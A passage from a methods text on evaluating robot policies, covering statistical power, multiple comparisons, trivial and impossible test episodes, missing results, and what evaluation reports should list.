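With 320 runs in total, each of the 16 cells in the four-by-four test of sensor noise and actuator error gets 20 runs, and its success rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Comparing each of the 15 disturbed cells with the clean one also raises the risk of false positives. If the comparisons were independent and no disturbance had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

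Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons controls the overall risk of a false positive but requires more runs. Distinguishing 60% from 70% would take about 650 runs per cell instead of 356, or more than 10,000 in total.

Researchers can learn more from a small number of runs if they choose one main question in advance. With 20 runs per cell, they can estimate the average effect of sensor noise by pooling all four levels of actuator error, which gives 80 runs per noise level. They can't pool runs this way to estimate an interaction. In a two-by-two test, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many runs. A non-significant interaction at 20 runs per cell is therefore very weak evidence that the two disturbances don't interact.

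### Episodes that should not count

Some episodes give good and bad policies the same result. In the robot-arm test by Kshirsagar and Rypkema, the policy had to place a box inside a marked circle. In 5 of the 200 scenes, the box started directly above the circle and the simulator recorded a success after about 0.3 s, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%.

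Removing the five scenes lowered the first policy's success rate from 15/200 (7.5%) to 10/195 (5.1%), so a third of its apparent successes had been free. The success rates of the other two seeds fell from 14% to 11.8% and from 5% to 2.6%. The ratio between the best and worst seeds' success rates therefore rose from 2.8 to 4.6.

Kshirsagar and Rypkema exclude successes that take less than one second. Such a rule can wrongly exclude real successes if a good policy is that fast. Here it applied to only the same five scenes for every policy, which shows that the scenes were at fault. The navigation equivalent is a robot that starts inside the success region. Testers can find such episodes by running a policy that does nothing, or one that immediately selects "stop".

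Impossible episodes have the opposite effect. If a test has N episodes, of which a are trivial and u are impossible, a policy with success rate s on the others will score

(a + s(N − a − u))/N.

With N = 200, a = 5 and u = 10, a policy with s = 70% scores 67.3% and one with s = 10% scores 11.8%. Both the trivial and the impossible episodes make the policies look more alike, because the trivial ones help the weak policy more and the impossible ones hurt the strong policy more.

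Removing episodes because a policy failed early would bias the result in the policy's favour. *PredActor* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, keeps early failures in every denominator of one of its comparisons. It labels inputs that its software can't process as "non-evaluable" instead of scoring them as failures. A report can show how much such missing results matter by counting them all as failures, then all as successes. If 60 of 100 episodes succeed, 30 fail and 10 can't be evaluated, the success rate is 67% among the evaluated episodes and between 60% and 70% overall.

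### What a report needs to include

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) shows why a success percentage alone is hard to interpret. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, the policy failed in all eight runs from the same arrangements. In another task, two policies placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it did not grasp or hold the bar, while the second always picked the bar up but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

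They recommend that researchers report:

- the exact success rule, written before the test;
- the number of runs in each condition as well as the percentage;
- when the runs took place, and whether the policies alternated within the same session;
- the starting conditions and how they relate to those in training;
- a statistical analysis of the uncertainty;
- the kinds of failure, with their frequency and a description.

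For navigation runs that may not finish, a report also needs:

- the time or step limit of every run, and the reason for any differences;
- separate counts of arrivals, collisions, wrong stops, declarations of failure and timeouts, with the time of each ending;
- the value that each kind of failure receives in any average time;
- the number of goals known to be unreachable, and how the researchers checked;
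- every excluded or repeated episode, the rule behind it, and the result with and without the exclusion;
- the number of training seeds, and whether runs share a start, a goal or a continuing learning process;
- the type and severity of each disturbance, and the number of comparisons made;
- any recovery routine or human help, with the success rate without it if available.
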